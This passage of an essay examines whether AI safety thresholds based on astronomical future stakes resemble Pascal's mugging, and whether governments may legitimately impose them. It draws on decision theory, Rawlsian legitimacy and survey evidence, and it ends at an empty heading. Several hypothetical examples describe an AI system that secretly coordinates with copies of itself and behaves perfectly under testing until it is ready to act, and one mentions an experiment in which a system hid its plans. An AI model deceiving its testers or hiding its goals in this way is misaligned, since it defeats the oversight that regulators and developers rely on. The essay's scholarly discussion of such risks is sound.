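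A regulator who sets capability thresholds by expected value has the same weakness. Suppose a developer that has just won approval for its own system warns the regulator about a rival's. The developer says that any system able to run month-long projects will secretly coordinate with copies of itself and eventually wipe out humanity. It adds that no test could reveal this, because the system would behave perfectly until it was ready. The regulator suspects that the developer is protecting its market and gives the story a probability of one in a trillion. If extinction would mean losing 10^16 lives, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. The regulator dismisses the warning because that is well below the million lives that would be lost to a mistaken restriction in the earlier example.

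The developer then points out that people might settle the Milky Way, in which case the loss would be 10^36 lives by Newberry's figures. Even if the regulator gives settlement only a one-in-a-million chance, the expected loss rises to 10^18 lives and the rival's system exceeds the threshold, although the regulator has learned nothing new about that system. The rival can reply with an untestable story about the first developer, and the regulator would then have to restrict both systems.

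An untestable warning may still be true. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes an AI trained to maximise the number of smiling humans, which could meet its specification better by filling the Solar System with microscopic pictures of them. Nobody could safely test this, but a regulator needs some reason to take one such scenario more seriously than another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the current level of policy concern about extinction from AI requires a correspondingly strong argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recommends looking at who is raising the concern, though it considers the mugging objection irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

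### A mugging without magic

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) replaces the magic with published research on the future of humanity. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that humanity will die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the only laboratory close to a vaccine belongs to the brewery that makes the beer and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill.

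Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pint will make the difference. He also accepts Bostrom's earthbound figure of 10^16 future lives. The expected value of the pint is therefore

10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. At the dialogue's figure of 20,000 days per life, that is still 2,000 days (the mugger says 200, apparently a slip), and Pascal buys the pint.

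The stranger then warns Pascal that "the future of humanity itself" will mug him for the rest of his life. He gives the example of choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the same shop has calming blue packaging, while the other's is bright orange and might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. He proposes to treat the risks as equal and choose the shop he prefers. The stranger replies that two risks are not equal just because someone can tell a story about each, and that with 10^16 lives at stake, the slightest difference outweighs any preference about groceries.

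This second mugging doesn't depend on anyone lying. A regulator who refused to meet lobbyists would still have to wonder whether a new translation app might one day garble a message between two nuclear powers. Balfour's version is therefore a harder test for the usual replies than the version in which a stranger claims to be a wizard.

### Should belief fall as the promise grows?

One way to resist Yudkowsky's stranger is to have a policy of ignoring blackmail. But *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward instead of making a threat. It also doesn't help against Balfour's mugger, who claims only to be passing on a warning, and a safety regulator can't have a policy of ignoring warnings.

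The philosopher Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom that Pascal should find the mugger less believable as the promised reward grows. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to come true, making the promise larger does not raise its expected value. Pascal already reasons this way about money, but he mistakenly states a single probability for every promise the mugger could make.

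Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to test this reply. Their Pascal sets the probability of receiving x happy days at

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

The expected reward is then less than a millionth of a day, whatever the mugger promises. But the mugger introduces his boss, who says that if the mugger was going to promise x days, another 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal doesn't know which x the mugger will choose, so he has to add up the expected rewards for every possible x. That sum has no limit, even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for his doubts about the boss. Pascal can escape by choosing a probability that falls exponentially with x, but the mugger asks what justifies the new formula other than Pascal's wish to keep his wallet.

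We have some independent reason to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. Swindlers have a motive to name large sums, and Hiller and Hasan add that a being with such powers would have little need for Pascal's money, so the request is itself evidence against the story. But that evidence doesn't get stronger as the promised sum grows. If it makes the powers a thousand times less likely, the mugger can offset it by promising a thousand times as much.

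Baumann's reply has little force against Balfour's mugger, because the mugger didn't choose the size of the stake. The figure of 10^16 lives depends on how long the Earth will stay habitable, not on his honesty. Kaczmarek's own solution has the same limitation. It would let people ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that could come about only if our best understanding of the world were badly wrong. That includes magic but not snow in Los Angeles, which is merely unlikely. Kaczmarek argues that even a mugger who begins with an ordinary story must eventually resort to fantasy as the reward grows. But Balfour's mugger can stop at 10^16 lives. That many lives, a secret plague and an unpaid electricity bill are all possible without new physics.

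### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. One visitor from the Seventh Dimension might reward Pascal for paying, but another might give him the same 1,000 quadrillion days for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think the second less likely. He considered the first only because the mugger mentioned it, and once he considers both, the two possible rewards cancel out.

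This doesn't justify Pascal in ignoring small risks in general, because remote possibilities cancel only when there is no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. Hiller and Hasan say that an unnecessary car journey adds slightly to the expected damage from climate change, and that no equally likely benefit offsets it. Pascal should likewise step away from the mugger if he might get hit, because stepping away makes that less likely.

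The rewards for paying and refusing cancel out only if their probabilities are almost equal. With Bostrom's numbers, the reward for refusing must be at least 99% as likely as the reward for paying, or Pascal should still hand over the wallet. If the mugger promises 10^30 days, the two probabilities must match to within one part in 100 trillion. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that they would never match that well, because the mugger's words must be at least slightly more likely under one story than the other. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal can't tell which reward is more likely. That seems a good practical reason to ignore both stories, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are equal.

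Balfour's mugger rejects exact cancelling for this reason. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works against him only where the risks are symmetrical, though they think some of his are. The two shops are a plausible example, since Pascal made up one story to match the other. The developer's warning may be another, because the regulator could equally imagine that the rival's system will be the one that saves humanity. The symmetry ends when there is evidence on one side, such as a test in which a system helps someone make a pathogen. Actual decisions about AI may involve large losses on both sides, so the regulator has to weigh the evidence for each.

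### A penalty for claims of vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why belief should fall in proportion to the stakes. If one decision settles the fate of N people, only a few people can be in a position to make it, so someone picked at random has roughly a 1/N chance of being one of them. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. When Pascal multiplies the stake by its probability, N cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

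Yudkowsky mainly worries that the penalty could make someone immune to evidence. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol, or 10^100, zeros), and the sky then splits open to show him at the controls of a computer running the universe. A listener who started at odds of a googolplex to one against him would need about a googol bits of evidence, far more than a brain can take in, and so would still have to call him a liar. The listener would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

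A partial answer is that the listener can pay the five dollars in response to the evidence while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Suppose the sight of the sky splitting is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the probability of honesty from 1/N to a billion/N, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky finds this answer suspiciously clever but knows of no better proposal, and would combine the penalty with the older one for complexity.

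The penalty has much less effect on claims about humanity's real prospects. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, all depending on the hundred billion or so people who have lived so far. The prior probability of being in that position is around 10^-68. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and anyone who looks around a room and sees that they are a human living on Earth has more than that.

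The same applies to Balfour's Pascal, who knows that he lives early in human history. If one person now alive will decide whether humanity survives, the chance that it is him is about one in eight billion. He gives the stranger's story a probability of one in a quadrillion, which is already more than 100,000 times lower, so the penalty gives him little reason to reduce it further. The penalty helps a regulator even less, because whoever sets the threshold is plainly one of the few people in a position to stop a dangerous AI system.

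### Shrinking weak estimates

Karnofsky's reply is that a rough estimate should count for less than a well-supported one. Someone who combines an estimate with what they already believe should give each a weight that reflects how reliable it is. Suppose experience suggests that the values of a person's possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A mugger claims that paying has value X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives an adjusted value of

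X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Beyond 1, the more the mugger promises, the less attention he deserves. A well-supported claim of 10, with an error of only 1, shrinks only to 5. Karnofsky contrasts this adjustment with the common practice of assuming that an estimate of X is 99.99% likely to be worthless, which leaves a value of 0.0001X that still grows without limit as X grows.

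The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that a bell curve suits the mugger's case. On Karnofsky's curve, the chance that an action is more than ten standard deviations better than average is less than 1 in 10^23. Preventing extinction would be much further out than that, so the curve virtually rules it out before anyone has looked at the evidence. If the curve leaves more room for extreme values, the adjusted estimate for a larger claim need not shrink towards zero.

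Even for ordinary charities, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Another commenter, David Barry, assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved came from the top 5% of the range. The expected cost per life before looking at a particular charity is then about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by only a factor of ten.

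Still, Karnofsky's reply works better against Balfour than the others do. The 10^16 lives may be a reasonable estimate, but the value of the pint also depends on two probabilities that Pascal made up, so the product deserves very little weight. The reply also works for the two shops, even if the remote risks aren't exactly equal, because they only have to shrink until the price of the groceries matters more.

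A regulator who reasons this way can tell the developer that citing a larger future population will not give an unsupported warning more weight. The developer would need evidence, such as a controlled experiment in which a system hid its plans, or several independent analyses that reached the same result. That removes much of the reward for exaggeration. But the regulator still has to choose a starting assumption, and no past technology has caused human extinction. A regulator who based the assumption entirely on that record would discount a true warning about the first system able to cause extinction just as much as a false one.

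## May a government impose thresholds that rest on contested values?

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, and a regulator restricts it because 10^16 future lives are at stake. The developer might accept the probability but deny that never existing is a loss to anyone. Why should the government enforce the regulator's view on this?

This is a question about legitimacy, a government's right to rule. Schmidt and Barrett explain that a legitimate government is at least morally permitted to use its power, and that on a stronger view people also have a duty to obey it. Being legitimate is different from being correct. An elected parliament can legitimately set a speed limit that is too low. A general who seizes power has no right to rule, even if the army builds excellent flood defences. A critic can therefore raise this objection without showing that strong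 longtermism is false. The objection applies mainly to governments, which can fine or imprison people, and much less to a company that decides not to release its own product.

### Three accounts of legitimacy

The oldest of the three accounts that Schmidt and Barrett discuss, associated with John Locke, holds that a state is legitimate only if it rules by the consent of the governed. This gives critics little basis for objecting to strict AI thresholds in particular, because hardly anyone has consented to the aviation rules either. Both fail the consent requirement unless general consent to the state is enough, in which case both meet it.

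On a second account, a threshold's legitimacy depends on how the government adopted it. If a fairly elected parliament votes for a very strict threshold, that threshold is legitimate, whatever the members believed about unborn people. The account gives less support to a regulator who puts 10^16 lives into a formula on their own initiative, because parliament may have told the agency to protect the public without ever deciding whether "the public" includes people who might live in a million years.

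The third account, public justification, places the strictest demands on a government's reasons. John Rawls developed it in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, even when they reason well, and that they should not use state power to impose their own answers on each other. A society's basic rules must instead be ones that all reasonable people can accept despite their different values. "Reasonable" here means willing to cooperate on fair terms with people who disagree. A reasonable person can be a Catholic, an atheist or a utilitarian, but cannot want to force that view on everyone else.

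This account gives the objection its clearest form:

1. A threshold that a government enforces restricts the liberty of developers and users.
2. Some thresholds are as strict as they are only because they treat the non-existence of unborn people as an overwhelming loss.
3. Reasonable people reject that claim about value.
4. A claim that reasonable people reject cannot justify restricting their liberty.
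5. So a government may not impose thresholds of that strictness.

This conclusion applies only to the extra strictness that comes from counting unborn people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object similarly to policies based on probabilities nobody can justify.

### Do thresholds restrict liberty?

A ban or delay removes options, since the developer can't sell the system and a patient can't use it to search for a treatment. But a catastrophe would remove far more, and governments often restrict some freedom now to protect more of it later. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt 2023) gives the example of a German climate bill that left too many of its emissions cuts to later years. Germany's Constitutional Court objected that this violated a duty to protect freedom over time.

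Schmidt concludes that people who value freedom should also value the freedom of future people, and that this can justify some restrictions today. This weakens the first premise, because concern for liberty now counts both for and against restrictions. The argument gives less support to restrictions meant to prevent extinction than to those meant to prevent other disasters. Schmidt distinguishes promoting freedom, which might include bringing more free people into existence, from respecting people's freedom, which we owe to persons. Schmidt assumes that respect gives us a reason not to create people who would have very little freedom, but no reason to create people who would have a lot.

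If an AI system might help a dictator take permanent control, a threshold that prevents this protects people who would otherwise be born under the dictatorship and lack freedoms they could have had. If the system might instead kill everyone, the future people in the calculation would never exist, so nobody would have failed to respect their freedom. The threshold would still protect the liberty and lives of everyone now alive. But to count the future people as well, the regulator must claim that a world with more free people is better, which is as contested as the claim that a world with more happy people is better.

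### Would concern for the living be enough?

People can want to avoid being killed without holding any view about unborn people. So if protecting people now alive justifies a threshold, premise 2 is false for that threshold and the objection fails. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that efforts to prevent extinction may well pass the test of public justification for this reason.

How far this goes depends on the probability of danger. In the table, a mistaken restriction is again assumed to cause one million deaths, and a dangerous system is assumed to kill all eight billion people alive.

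| Probability that the system is dangerous | Expected deaths among people now alive | Does this alone justify the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | No |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | No |

In the first row, the regulator can defend the restriction to almost anyone. In the last row, the expected loss among people now alive is less than one life, so only the loss of future people could outweigh a million deaths. The developer in the opening example is in the third row and so has a real complaint. A regulator who thinks the danger is one in 100 can ignore this dispute and base the argument on the lives of people now alive, as Shulman and Thornley do.

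Schmidt and Barrett also note that longtermists and everyone else agree only up to a point. The injustice of letting living people die may not support treating tiny reductions in the risk of extinction as hugely important. It also does not clearly support treating extinction as much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but from which humanity recovers.

### Is this the kind of claim that public reason excludes?

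Rawls wanted basic laws to be justified without relying on comprehensive doctrines, his term for broad views about what is valuable in life, including utilitarianism and the major religions. The claim that extra happy lives make the world better is narrower than a whole doctrine, and people with very different outlooks accept it. But it raises Rawls's concern because well-informed people have argued about it for decades without agreeing, and no experiment could settle it. Some hold that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, others deny that enough small harms can outweigh a grave one, and nobody has shown that either group is unreasonable.

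If the non-existence of happy people is an overwhelming loss, a government would also have a reason to fine couples who choose not to have children. A longtermist can fairly answer that such a law would be a far worse intrusion than an AI rule and would probably do little for the long-term future. But most people would still say that the government has no right to count the missing children as a loss.

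Rawls applied the requirement of public reason mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He thought citizens could often vote according to their wider values on other matters, such as preserving a wilderness. A rule that delays a new chatbot by a month looks like ordinary legislation of this sort, but other rules would not. Schmidt and Barrett recount that Bostrom has asked whether a world in which anyone could build a pandemic pathogen in a garage would need global surveillance. A threshold that required inspectors to monitor private computers would affect basic liberties, so the full requirement would apply.

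The other complication is that concern for future generations is already part of public life. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), an article by the legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter on the constitutional law site *Verfassungsblog*, cites a finding that about a third of all constitutions in force refer to future generations. A regulator who mentions our descendants is therefore appealing to a value with public standing. But most of these clauses concern the environment or natural resources. They protect people who will exist from harm, which is much easier to accept than the view that it is a loss if people never exist.

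### What Rawls's contracting parties would want

To work out what people owe each other, Rawls imagined in *A Theory of Justice* that parties choose principles for their society from an "original position", in which they don't know their wealth, talents, religion or generation. They must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that the parties in Rawls's original position would worry greatly about existential risk, although Rawls never discussed it. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that endangered its survival. Rawls also accepted that meeting basic needs comes before even the basic liberties, since liberties are worthless to people who cannot use them. An existential catastrophe would leave those needs unmet.

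Porter and Gibbons add that the parties would worry even if they thought only about their own generation. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is about one in six. Even if that is ten times too high, a one-in-60 chance of catastrophe would alarm anyone facing it.

One objection is that extinction harms merely possible people, who are not represented in the original position. Porter and Gibbons reply that the parties represent one real generation without knowing which. The parties' duty to later generations comes from the idea of society as a fair scheme of cooperation over time, so it doesn't depend on owing anything to particular people who may never exist. The argument aims to protect each citizen's fundamental interests and is not utilitarian, because it doesn't add up welfare across everyone who might live.

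This argument helps a regulator who wants to take extinction seriously without relying on population ethics, but it gives much less support to thresholds based on astronomical stakes. Nothing in the argument makes the parties' concern grow in proportion to the number of people who could exist, so it does not matter to them whether the future holds 10^14 or 10^45 lives. They want each generation to carry a fair share of the burden and do what it reasonably can. Giving up a million lives to remove a one-in-10-billion chance of disaster is hard to describe as a fair share.

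The parties may also rely only on general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons think the danger of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic meets this standard, but they list misaligned AI (AI with the wrong goals) among the risks whose status people still dispute. Their argument therefore supports a general duty to reduce existential risk, but a regulator would need further evidence to derive an AI threshold from it.

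Porter and Gibbons focus mainly on the implications for democracy. They argue that voters are often ignorant and irrational about politics and that elections reward politicians for short-term benefits, so they doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. They conclude that the parties have reason to drop democracy as a requirement of justice and to allow "political experimentalism", in which societies could try other systems, such as giving more power to informed voters or choosing lawmakers by lot.

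They call the reason significant but say that other considerations could outweigh it, including Rawls's argument that equal votes support citizens' self-respect. They don't claim to know which system is best, or even that democracy is worse than the alternatives. The systems they would allow must keep all the other liberties, such as freedom of conscience, so they are not defending dictatorship.

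On the available evidence, democracies provide for later generations better than autocracies do. *The Semi-Future Democracy* (Santos Campos, 2024) reports a comparison by the writer Roman Krznaric, who used an index of how well countries provide for later generations. Democracies made up 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries, and they averaged 60 points against 42 for autocracies. Porter and Gibbons can rightly reply that untried systems might do better still, but that possibility is a weak reason for taking away anyone's equal vote. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a defence of strict thresholds, because a government that wants to impose a contested value needs a fair vote behind it more than most governments do.

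### Can any threshold be neutral?

A longtermist can reply that giving future people no weight is also a moral position. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because it would end human history could reasonably reject that position. Anyone who uses the break-even formula must choose a value for L, and some people will object to any value.

A compromise between the two views isn't neutral, because the resulting rule is still much closer to the longtermist one. If the regulator gives the 10^16 future lives only 1% of the weight that strong longtermists want, L is still about 10^14, and the break-even probability is 1 in 100 million. That is about 12,500 times as strict as the rule for people now alive, while the rule with full longtermist weight would be only 100 times stricter still.

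Defenders of public justification have a better answer. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force, so if reasonable people can't agree that a loss is real, the government leaves it out of the case for coercion. The regulator can do this without holding that future people are worthless. Similarly, a state with no official religion refuses to punish people based on one view about God, but it doesn't deny that God exists.

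The burden of justification is less clear when the person asking for freedom endangers others. Releasing a risky system exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, and they can demand a justification from the developer just as the developer demands one from the government. But their complaint is that the system might kill them, which supports the threshold of 1 in 8,000 and gives no reason to lower it towards 1 in 10 billion.

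Complete neutrality is therefore impossible, but the two positions are not equally contested. Everyone in the dispute accepts that killing eight billion people would be a catastrophe, and they disagree about how much the loss of future generations adds to it. A rule based only on the shared belief is easier for dissenters to accept. It may still be a bad rule if the longtermists are right about value, and judging laws by whether people can accept them carries that risk.

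### Can high stakes override the objection?

Some defenders of strict thresholds would accept everything so far and reply that too much is at stake for legitimacy to decide the matter. Schmidt and Barrett set out a "stakes-sensitivity argument", which they adapt from Greaves and MacAskill:

- When the stakes are very high, good and bad consequences largely outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy.
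- When institutions significantly affect the expected value of the long-term future, the stakes are very high.
- So consequences should largely determine which of those institutions to choose.

The first premise is plausible. In a flood, officials may seize private boats without asking whether every owner shares their values. Even Robert Nozick, a libertarian who gave property rights enormous weight, allowed that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override them. Schmidt and Barrett also cite John Halstead's argument that nearly all major theories of democracy imply that when the stakes are very high, we should use whatever procedure produces the best results.

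The argument fails as a reply to this objection because of its second premise. At a one-in-10-billion chance of danger, the stakes are very high only if the missing future lives count as a loss, which the developer denies. A longtermist can use the argument to explain their support for the threshold, but not to show the developer that the ordinary requirements of legitimacy no longer apply.

The same argument could also justify religious persecution. A government that believed heresy led to eternal suffering would put the stakes higher than any longtermist does. Longtermists have far better evidence for their beliefs about the future. But liberal societies became tolerant partly by agreeing that nobody's contested view of ultimate value would settle what others may do, not by checking whose estimate of the stakes was best supported.

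### Emergency powers

A different argument is that high stakes change what counts as legitimate. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022), the political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that legitimacy depends partly on a government's ability to keep people safe. Keeping people safe is normally compatible with democracy and individual rights, but it can conflict with them in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people came to see severe limits on movement and meeting as legitimate. Mittiga argues that climate change is a graver threat and may therefore make similarly authoritarian measures legitimate. Mittiga concludes that governments should act early to prevent such a crisis.

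Schmidt and Barrett point out that longtermists could extend this to anything that protects the long-term future, but they expect most theorists to refuse. Many people think a state can lose its legitimacy by behaving very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. If a foreign power ran a country's hospitals brilliantly, the inhabitants would still be entitled to ask who had put it in charge. Santos Campos similarly argues that if democracy's legitimacy came from good results, a democratic government would become illegitimate whenever some other system would have done better.

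Thresholds based on astronomical stakes also lack two features of Mittiga's case. First, his case concerns the safety of the people the government rules, whereas the strictest thresholds protect almost nobody now alive. Second, it concerns emergencies that end, as a pandemic does, whereas a minute chance of extinction would justify an emergency for as long as anyone built new software. Schmidt and Barrett warn that longtermists should fear a perpetual state of emergency, because it could let a bad government or a mistaken set of values become permanent. The political scientists Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace reject emergency powers even for climate change, arguing that such powers are inherently dangerous. Mittiga responds to their argument in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025).

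### Do present governments rule future people?

Both replies above accept that the government has to justify itself to people now alive. Schmidt and Barrett report that the philosopher Tyler John argues this duty extends to future people. In his view, governments owe their subjects a justification because of some relation between them, such as coercion or domination, and whatever that relation is, it also holds between present governments and future people. If so, a government that ignored future people would be failing some of those it rules, and legitimacy might even require long-term policies.

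The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments can rule future people, since future people can repeal any law we pass. Santos Campos suggests testing such claims by looking backwards. We are the future people of the Middle Ages, so we can ask whether medieval landlords governed or dominated us. Students who agree that we have duties to the future tend to disagree with one another when Santos Campos asks them such questions.

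Beckman's reply works for ordinary legislation but not for irreversible changes. If a government today let an AI system entrench a permanent dictatorship, the people born under it could not repeal anything. They could reasonably say that we had settled their political system for them, and John's view is most convincing in such cases.

Extinction is a different case because, although nobody could repeal it, it would leave no future people for us to have ruled. Schmidt and Barrett raise the same difficulty about justice, since it is hard to say whom we have treated unjustly if no future people come to exist. John's argument therefore gives a regulator a good reason to consider the interests of people who will live with the consequences of a threshold, but not to count 10^16 people who are never born as extra constituents who object to that. The people who will live with the consequences may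 want both protection from dictators and the medicines that an overcautious rule would delay.

### What surveys find

Premise 3 is about reasonable people rather than average ones, but surveys can at least show whether people outside philosophy departments disagree too. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, asking 1,251 British people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference considered extinction "uniquely bad".

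Separate groups saw different versions. One received no further prompt. Another was reminded that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. A third was told that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran the first and last versions with 196 Oxford students.

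| Sample | No prompt | Reminder of the long-term future | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |

The rise across each row is somewhat encouraging for longtermists. Schubert and colleagues caution that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views, and they found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. But even after reading about a utopia, about a quarter of the British participants disagreed. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the researchers asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

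The high figures also show less support for astronomical stakes than they seem to. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus the lost future. A participant who only adds up losses will choose the second if they value the future at more than 4.8 billion lives. Replacing 10^16 with that figure in the formula changes the break-even probability from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 12,800. Someone can therefore think extinction uniquely bad and still reject nearly all the extra strictness that 10^16 produces.

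Martínez and Winter found broad support for protecting future people by law. They asked more than 500 legal academics in the English-speaking world and more than 1,000 American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. For people in the far future, both liberals and conservatives wanted about two and a half to three times as much protection as they thought the law currently gives. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) found the same pattern among 2,938 people in ten countries, who favoured more legal protection for future people and in some scenarios put their interests ahead of those of people now alive.

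But asking how much the law should protect future people encourages participants to imagine people who will exist. Participants aren't asked whether preventing someone's existence is a loss, or what living people should give up. In Martínez and Winter's surveys, participants wanted the law to protect the far future only about as much as they thought it already protects living people. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) made the trade-off explicit in six American studies with 5,095 participants, who chose between saving fewer lives now and more lives later. The less certain the later benefit was, the more people preferred to save present lives, especially when the future beneficiaries were more distant. Strong longtermists would ask them to favor the future lives despite the uncertainty whenever the numbers are large enough.

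Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence on extinction in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, using data they collected between 2022 and 2024. They asked about extinction in general, and in some studies named advanced AI as one possible cause. In a survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

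The median American participant put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median in a Chinese sample of 143 was 15%. But the Americans said the chance would have to be 30%, and the Chinese participants 40%, before reducing it should become the top priority. A risk can justify a safety rule at a much lower probability than would make it the top priority, so these figures are not break-even probabilities. They do suggest that few people reason as the formula does.

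Coleman and colleagues also tested whether instruction would change this. They trained some participants in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes and told them to apply it. Most answered the practice questions correctly, but the training made no difference to how highly they ranked extinction against other issues or to the probability they required. Participants may have struggled to transfer the method to a new subject, or may have had moral reasons that the method leaves out. Either way, a regulator can't assume that explaining the arithmetic would lead people to accept a threshold based on astronomical stakes.

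### Popularity and public justification

Martínez and Winter describe the support they found as a "democratic mandate". On the procedural account of legitimacy, this support is a step towards a mandate, since a parliament that shares its voters' concern for the future may write that concern into law. But an opinion poll is not a vote, because people answer survey questions without hearing the opposing case or learning what they would have to give up for the policy. The answers in Coleman and colleagues' studies were very different when participants had to rank extinction against healthcare.

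On Rawls's account, even a fair vote would not be enough to justify a law that affected basic liberties. If 80% of a country's citizens belonged to one church, a law requiring everyone to attend its services might be popular, but its supporters could not give the other 20% a reason they could accept. Likewise, if most participants voted for a threshold of 1 in 10 billion because they thought extinction uniquely bad, the minority would live under a rule justified only by a value they reasonably reject.

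A rule can be unpopular even though everybody has reason to accept it, as quarantine rules often are. If a system had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone alive, a regulator who restricted it could justify the decision even to users who loved the product and had never worried about extinction. The regulator would have to show them the evidence about the system, but would not have to persuade them that unborn people count.

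## How small are the probabilities, and can they be justified?

People who want strict AI rules often answer the comparison with Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the danger isn't remote, since many researchers put it at 1% or more. Critics reply that the argument still depends on a minuscule chance. Both can be right, because they often mean different probabilities.

### Three probabilities

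Three probabilities are relevant: that AI causes an existential catastrophe; that a particular decision, such as restricting one system, prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened; and that humanity would have a vast future if it survived.

Suppose a donor is thinking of giving $1,000 to research on AI safety. They put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 1%. If it is going to, they think there is a one-in-100-million chance that the donation prevents it. They also give a 1-in-10,000 chance to a future in which people settle the Milky Way and 10^36 of them eventually live. The probability that the donation secures that future is

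10^-2 × 10^-8 × 10^-4 = 10^-14,

or one in 100 trillion. The expected value is still 10^22 lives, which would swamp anything else the donor could do with the money. A 1% risk is nothing like a mugger's promise, but the product is.

If the donor counts only the eight billion people now alive, and not any future population of the Milky Way, the $1,000 donation saves 0.8 lives in expectation. That is a good return, though the chance that the donation saves anyone is only one in 10 billion.

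Some critics object mainly to the speculation about a vast future, so arguing that AI is very dangerous doesn't answer them. The danger may even support their objection, because a species that faced such dangers every century would be less likely to last long enough to fill a galaxy. Defenders of strict rules can reply that a much smaller future is enough for their argument. A steady population of ten billion, with each person living for 80 years, would add up to a trillion lives within 8,000 years. If a mistaken restriction leads to one million deaths, as in the earlier examples, a trillion future lives lower the break-even probability to about one in a million, so defenders need a speculative future only to justify thresholds far below that.

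### Why governments are less exposed than donors

A simple calculation illustrates Schmidt and Barrett's point that institutions have a better chance of making a difference. Suppose the 1% risk comes in equal parts from 100 major AI systems, so that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction. A regulator who restricts one of them removes perhaps half of its danger, since someone elsewhere may build the same thing. The restriction then has a 1-in-20,000 chance of preventing extinction, 500,000 times the donor's chance. A leading developer deciding whether to release its own model is in a similar position.

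Among people now alive, the restriction saves 400,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the million that would be lost if it were a mistake. If the total risk were 10% instead of 1%, the restriction would save four million and be justified. Neither calculation is Pascalian, and the regulator has the ordinary problem of finding out whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%.

Splitting a risk into parts can introduce errors. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had assumed that Trump needed to survive six stages and had a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at each later stage should be higher than 50%. Similarly, if one AI system turned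 out to be dangerous, its successors probably would be too, so the regulator would be wrong to split the risk evenly over 100 systems.

### What forecasters have predicted

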